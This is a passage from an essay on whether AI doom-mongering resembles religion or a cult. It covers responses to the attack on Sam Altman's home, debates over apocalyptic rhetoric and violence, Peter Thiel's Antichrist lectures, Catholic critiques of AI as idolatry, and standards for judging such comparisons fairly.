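Yudkowsky's practical argument is a good answer to anyone who thinks that a belief in extinction logically leads to murder. It is less likely to stop a reader who disagrees with him about strategy. One commenter on the essay suggests that the attacker may have hoped to frighten other executives out of the industry. Another objects that the puppy analogy doesn't capture how such a person thinks, because Altman, unlike the puppies, has some influence on the problem. Yudkowsky chose the practical argument deliberately, since people who distrust doomers may also doubt their morals. Mowshowitz makes the moral argument too, writing that such violence "would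 be immoral even if it were effective".

Yudkowsky's words about airstrikes remain in dispute. Liron Shapira, who shares many of his fears, debated them with the engineer John Alioto, who thinks they were violent rhetoric that helped create the conditions for the attack. Shapira replied that he is acting as if the danger is urgent but is "absolutely not" calling for lawless violence. Shapira is right about what Yudkowsky proposed, but Alioto's claim is about the effect on readers, which a careful definition of lawful force can't settle.

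### Frightening language and violence

Jordyn Abrams, who studies extremism at George Washington University, argues in *Less Apocalyptic Rhetoric Can Help Mitigate Anti-Tech Violence* (2026) that people who expect an imminent apocalypse may accept more risk and support more extreme acts. One example is the Islamic State, which used prophecies about the end of days to create urgency and justify brutality. Another is the Zizians, a cult-like group linked to six deaths, whose leader came from the rationalist community and drifted towards violence as a way to stop AI.

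The word "cult" fits the Zizians better than it fits anything known about Moreno-Gama, because they were at least a group with a leader. Abrams notes that the leader does not represent rationalists as a whole. Apocalyptic belief by itself is also a very poor guide to who is dangerous. In a 2022 poll that Abrams cites, nearly 40 per cent of Americans, or roughly 100 million adults, believed they were living in the end times, and almost none of them attack anyone.

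Abrams also observes that the industry's leaders have used much of this language. Musk has called AI a "fundamental existential risk", and Altman told a Senate subcommittee that his "worst fears" were that the industry would do significant harm to the world. If frightening people about AI made a speaker responsible for the attack, the victim would be partly responsible too, which is absurd.

Abrams wants the people who build AI to talk about its risks with "facts and not fear", which is hard for anyone who thinks the facts are frightening. Mowshowitz offers a more usable rule. He thinks people who believe that everyone will die if anyone builds superintelligence should say so, because it is a claim about cause and effect. But they should stop calling AI developers murderers or saying that the companies brought violence on themselves, because they are then telling listeners whom to punish.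 He uses this rule to criticise some activists on his own side, and says PauseAI should take the risks of its rhetoric more seriously.

### Peter Thiel's Antichrist

In 2025 the investor Peter Thiel, a founder of the data company Palantir, gave a series of lectures in San Francisco about the Antichrist, the deceiver who in Christian prophecy rules the world before its end. Abrams summarises them as a warning about "a luddite antichrist" and a possible Armageddon. Thiel argued, as he had in an interview that summer, that such a figure could win power by constantly talking about catastrophe and promising safety from it. On this reasoning, people who want the world to restrain AI would be helping the Antichrist gain power.

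In his lectures, Thiel gives doomers a role in his own religion rather than accusing them of having one. This accusation is much worse, since someone who serves the Antichrist is evil as well as mistaken. But a tyrant could exploit a true warning about AI as easily as a false one, so the lectures don't help anyone decide whether the warning is true.

They do contain a worry that an atheist could share, that any institution strong enough to ban AI everywhere might become oppressive. Yudkowsky answers in his essay that governments slowed the spread of nuclear weapons without a world dictatorship, though some people in the 1940s and 1950s had thought they would need one. Historians can help with this argument because it is about how inspectors and treaties work. Chips are harder to compare with uranium than he suggests, because companies all over the world want them for ordinary business.

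### Warnings against idolatry

That November, Pope Leo XIV called on people who build AI to "cultivate moral discernment". Andreessen posted a mocking reply, then deleted it after a backlash (Gizmodo, *Marc Andreessen Deletes Post Criticizing the Pope After Backlash*, 2025). The Tech Oversight Project (2025), which campaigns against the power of large technology companies, responded by calling the industry's leaders "self-styled God-Kings" who label anyone who wants AI safety "the antichrist".

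In January 2025 the Vatican published *Antiqua et nova*, a note on artificial and human intelligence, which calls putting a human artefact in God's place idolatry. The Bible mocks idols because they have mouths but cannot speak. AI can speak, or appear to, so the note describes it as potentially more seductive than traditional idols. It adds that people who worshipped AI would really be worshipping humanity and would become slaves to their own work. Durkheim similarly thought that all worship was really directed at human society, but he didn't consider this a sin.

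The pope returned to AI in an encyclical in 2026. In *Pope Leo and the AI apocalypses*, Schneider (2026) sees a central thread of the encyclical as an attempt to counter the "secular apocalypses" that have spread in AI culture. *Meet TESCREAL, Silicon Valley’s New Faith*, by the Catholic writer Eric Sammons (2026), applies Torres's theory to the people driving the AI revolution and calls their movement "an ape of Catholicism". In *Religion And Rogue AI*, the religion blogger religionprof (2026) worries less that AI will rebel than that people will "treat the work of their hands as divine".

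For these writers, "religious" cannot be an insult. They object to people giving a machine the trust that belongs to God, and this objection doesn't depend on any forecast about AI. To a Catholic, a superintelligence that cured every disease still wouldn't be God. An atheist can't simply borrow the objection, though. The computer scientist Cal Newport comes close to doing so in *The Pope vs. Silicon Valley*, where he compares the industry's ambitions to the Tower of Babel and concludes, "Leave the religion to the Pope". But his alternative, that executives build things people want, is business advice.

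Some religious criticism of AI does not depend on anyone believing in superintelligence. Colton Bernasol's *The price of AI’s techno-religious promises*, in The Christian Century, describes a seminary lecture where a chatbot began picking up its own voice from the loudspeakers and stopped working properly. While the lecturer struggled to fix it, someone in the audience defended AI by saying it would let everybody become a manager. Bernasol sees this as a fusion of religion, technology and capitalism, and argues that such promises demand sacrifices from workers and the environment.

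### An accusation that fits everyone

Almost everyone in the debate has now been accused of religious thinking. In *What Policymakers and the Public Need to Know About the Cult of AI*, the researcher Nathalie Maréchal (2026) asks why societies are betting the economy and democracy on "cult-like beliefs", referring to SpaceX's pitch to investors ahead of its flotation in June. Fortune (2023) described the optimism of Andreessen's manifesto as "more like blind faith". Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, said that people in the industry who talk about building one true AI sound as if "they think they're creating God or something". According to the National Catholic Reporter, he said this on a podcast while promoting his own company's AI.

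Boosters can call doomers religious, critics can say the same of boosters, and one booster can say it of another, so the accusation can't show which of them is wrong. It also doesn't answer any claim about AI. Investors in SpaceX might make money even if Maréchal is right that they are in the grip of a cult.

Denying the accusation doesn't help much. After the attack on Altman's home, Mowshowitz collected posts from people who argued that doomers who condemned violence couldn't really believe in extinction. One told them to have "the courage of your convictions" or be quiet. These critics treated doomers as frauds for condemning the attack, but praising it would have made them look like dangerous fanatics.

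A critic who would become more confident that the doomers are a cult whether or not they condemned the attack has decided before hearing their answer. Under probability theory, the two responses cannot both raise the critic's estimate, because the possible new estimates, weighted by their likelihood, must average out to the original one. Suppose the critic thinks there is a 60 per cent chance that the doomers are a cult and an 80 per cent chance that they will condemn the attack. If condemnation would raise the first estimate to 70 per cent, failure to condemn would have to lower it to 20 per cent, since 0.8 × 70 + 0.2 × 20 = 60.

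### What outsiders have reason to notice

Defenders of the comparison can reply that it was never meant to refute anyone's forecast. *Sex, AI, and the Apocalypse* (Duncan, 2026) is a long and hostile history of the rationalist movement. Duncan accuses the movement of fostering "salvation stories", abusive experiments and race science, calls Yudkowsky a prophet with apostles, and thinks the history matters because former members now ask the public to trust them about AI.

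The best argument for the comparison with religion is that few people can check a claim about how a model behaves in training, so they have to judge whether the person making it is reliable. A patient who knows nothing about surgery can still reasonably ask about a hospital's record. If a community has let its leaders go unquestioned, outsiders should want to know before they give its members a say over the law. But the record has to be relevant to the person being judged. An engineer who joined an AI safety team in 2025 isn't responsible for what happened in a shared house in Berkeley ten years earlier.

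The comparison with religion brings to mind habits of deference, schism and certainty, and outsiders can look for each of them. Brennan told Religion News Service about parties where "half of the party thinks that the other half is driving humanity extinct". This disagreement should worry a newcomer, since people who know the subject well can't agree on whether Anthropic is preventing a disaster or causing one. But the group is also unlike a cult, because cult members usually cut off people who disagree, and these people still go to the same parties.

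The evidence that people who fear AI defer to Yudkowsky is also mixed. Many of them first learned to fear it from him, but he thinks disaster is nearly certain with current methods, while Christiano puts the chance at 50 per cent and Amodei at 25. Followers who took their estimates from a prophet would agree more closely. The complaint about certainty fits Yudkowsky much better than it fits most people who share his concern.

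### When the comparison is fair

A fair critic would first name the belief and show that the person they are criticizing holds it. Brennan says Torres often fails to do this. Maréchal describes the AI that companies promise as "sentient, omniscient and omnipotent", but Amodei, for one, has published a list of things it could not do. A claim that SpaceX promises omnipotence could be checked against its prospectus.

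Showing that somebody has ignored evidence is harder. Lawfare's review of Yudkowsky and Soares's book makes a start by observing that much has changed in AI since 2022 while Yudkowsky's pessimism "has remained stable". That alone doesn't prove he ignored anything, since some of the changes may have supported his view. A critic would have to name a result that should have reassured him and show that he had no good answer to it. The review mostly disputes the book's premises instead, and Yudkowsky can answer those objections without having to prove that he isn't a prophet.

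Critics should also apply the standard to their own side. Andreessen's manifesto uses the phrase "a form of murder" and implies that people who want to slow AI down are murderers. Around the time of the attack on Altman's home, Gary Marcus, a critic of the AI industry, said that an investor had called for violence against him. If a reader of the manifesto attacked someone like Marcus, Andreessen would presumably not accept "moral and legal responsibility".

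Yudkowsky doesn't fully meet the standard either. He objects when people claim to know that doomers secretly favour violence, but in the same essay he guesses that some accelerationists would find an attack on Altman acceptable because it would help their cause. He does at least have evidence, in the form of posts in which these accelerationists taunted doomers to act, and he calls them "bad apples and not a bad barrel".

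Torres may soon have more influence than any other critic. In *The Overton Window Shifts Toward TESCREAL*, Torres (2026) announces plans to found an institute to oppose the ideologies behind attempts to build a "Digital God", and hopes to reach young progressives who enter Congress in January. But Torres, like the doomers, expects the race to AGI to end in human extinction, so if that forecast were enough to make someone religious, Torres would be religious too.
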